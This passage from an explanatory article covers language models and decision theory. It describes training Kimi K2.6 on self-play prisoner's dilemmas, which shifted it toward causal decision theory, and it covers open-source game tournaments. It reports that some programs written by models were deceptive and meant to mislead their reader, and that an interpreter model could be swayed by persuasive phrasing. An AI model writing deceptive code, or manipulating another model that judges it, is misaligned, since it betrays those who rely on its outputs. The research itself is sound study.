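The post on Kimi also shows that training can change these attitudes. The researchers had Kimi K2.6 play prisoner's dilemmas explicitly against copies of itself, in which a player could give up one point so that the other player gained two. The model produced 16 replies to each prompt, and the researchers scored each reply by the average result it would get against the other 15. Training then made replies that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

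This method rewards defection even among copies. Suppose eight replies cooperate and eight defect. A cooperating reply faces seven cooperators among the other 15, so its average score is

2 × 7/15 − 1 ≈ −0.07

A reply that defects faces eight cooperators and gives up nothing, so it scores 2 × 8/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore makes defection more common, even though every reply would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. Each score is calculated with the other replies held fixed, as in the dominance argument.

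After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The net shift was about 32% of the answers that had originally agreed only with EDT. Kimi never called cooperating with a twin irrational before training, but did so in 18 of 20 replies afterwards.

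The researchers deliberately made the effect easy to produce, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the preferences of capable models as expert testimony. A model may favour a theory because of how its developers scored its answers. The models were also trained on much of the human debate, so their agreement with one side is not independent evidence.

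### Models that write and read programs

Experiments on simulating a particular agent let players inspect one another's strategies. Early attempts with human programmers had limited success. In a 2013 tournament, each program received its opponent's source code, but analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A tournament the following year instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

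Language models can write programs and explain what other programs do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading models predict and classify programs' strategies. The models also submitted programs to play for them, revised the programs over repeated games, and competed in an evolving population. Some programs cooperated and reached approximate program equilibria, others only maximised their payoffs, and some were deceptive. Reading an opponent's program thus makes conditional cooperation possible, but a model can also write a program to mislead its reader.

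*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) extends the *dictator game*, in which one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. The strategies are written in ordinary prose, and a language model interprets them. A strategy can depend on the other player's strategy, so two strategies can cooperate when they are recognised as having similar conditions. An extra space or a reworded line need not prevent cooperation, as it does with CliqueBot, because the interpreter can respond to what a strategy means. But both players have to trust the interpreter, which could misread a condition or be swayed by a persuasive phrase, whereas a proof that a program will cooperate doesn't depend on interpretation.

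Models have also helped with the proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) translates part of the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It covers programs that simulate their opponents, programs that search for proofs up to a fixed length, and a program that has only partial information about its opponent and so takes a weighted vote over several hypotheses about it. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and agents built on Claude models wrote most of the code. The work shows that current models can use the formal tools of the simulation route, at least when the programs are small enough to define exactly.
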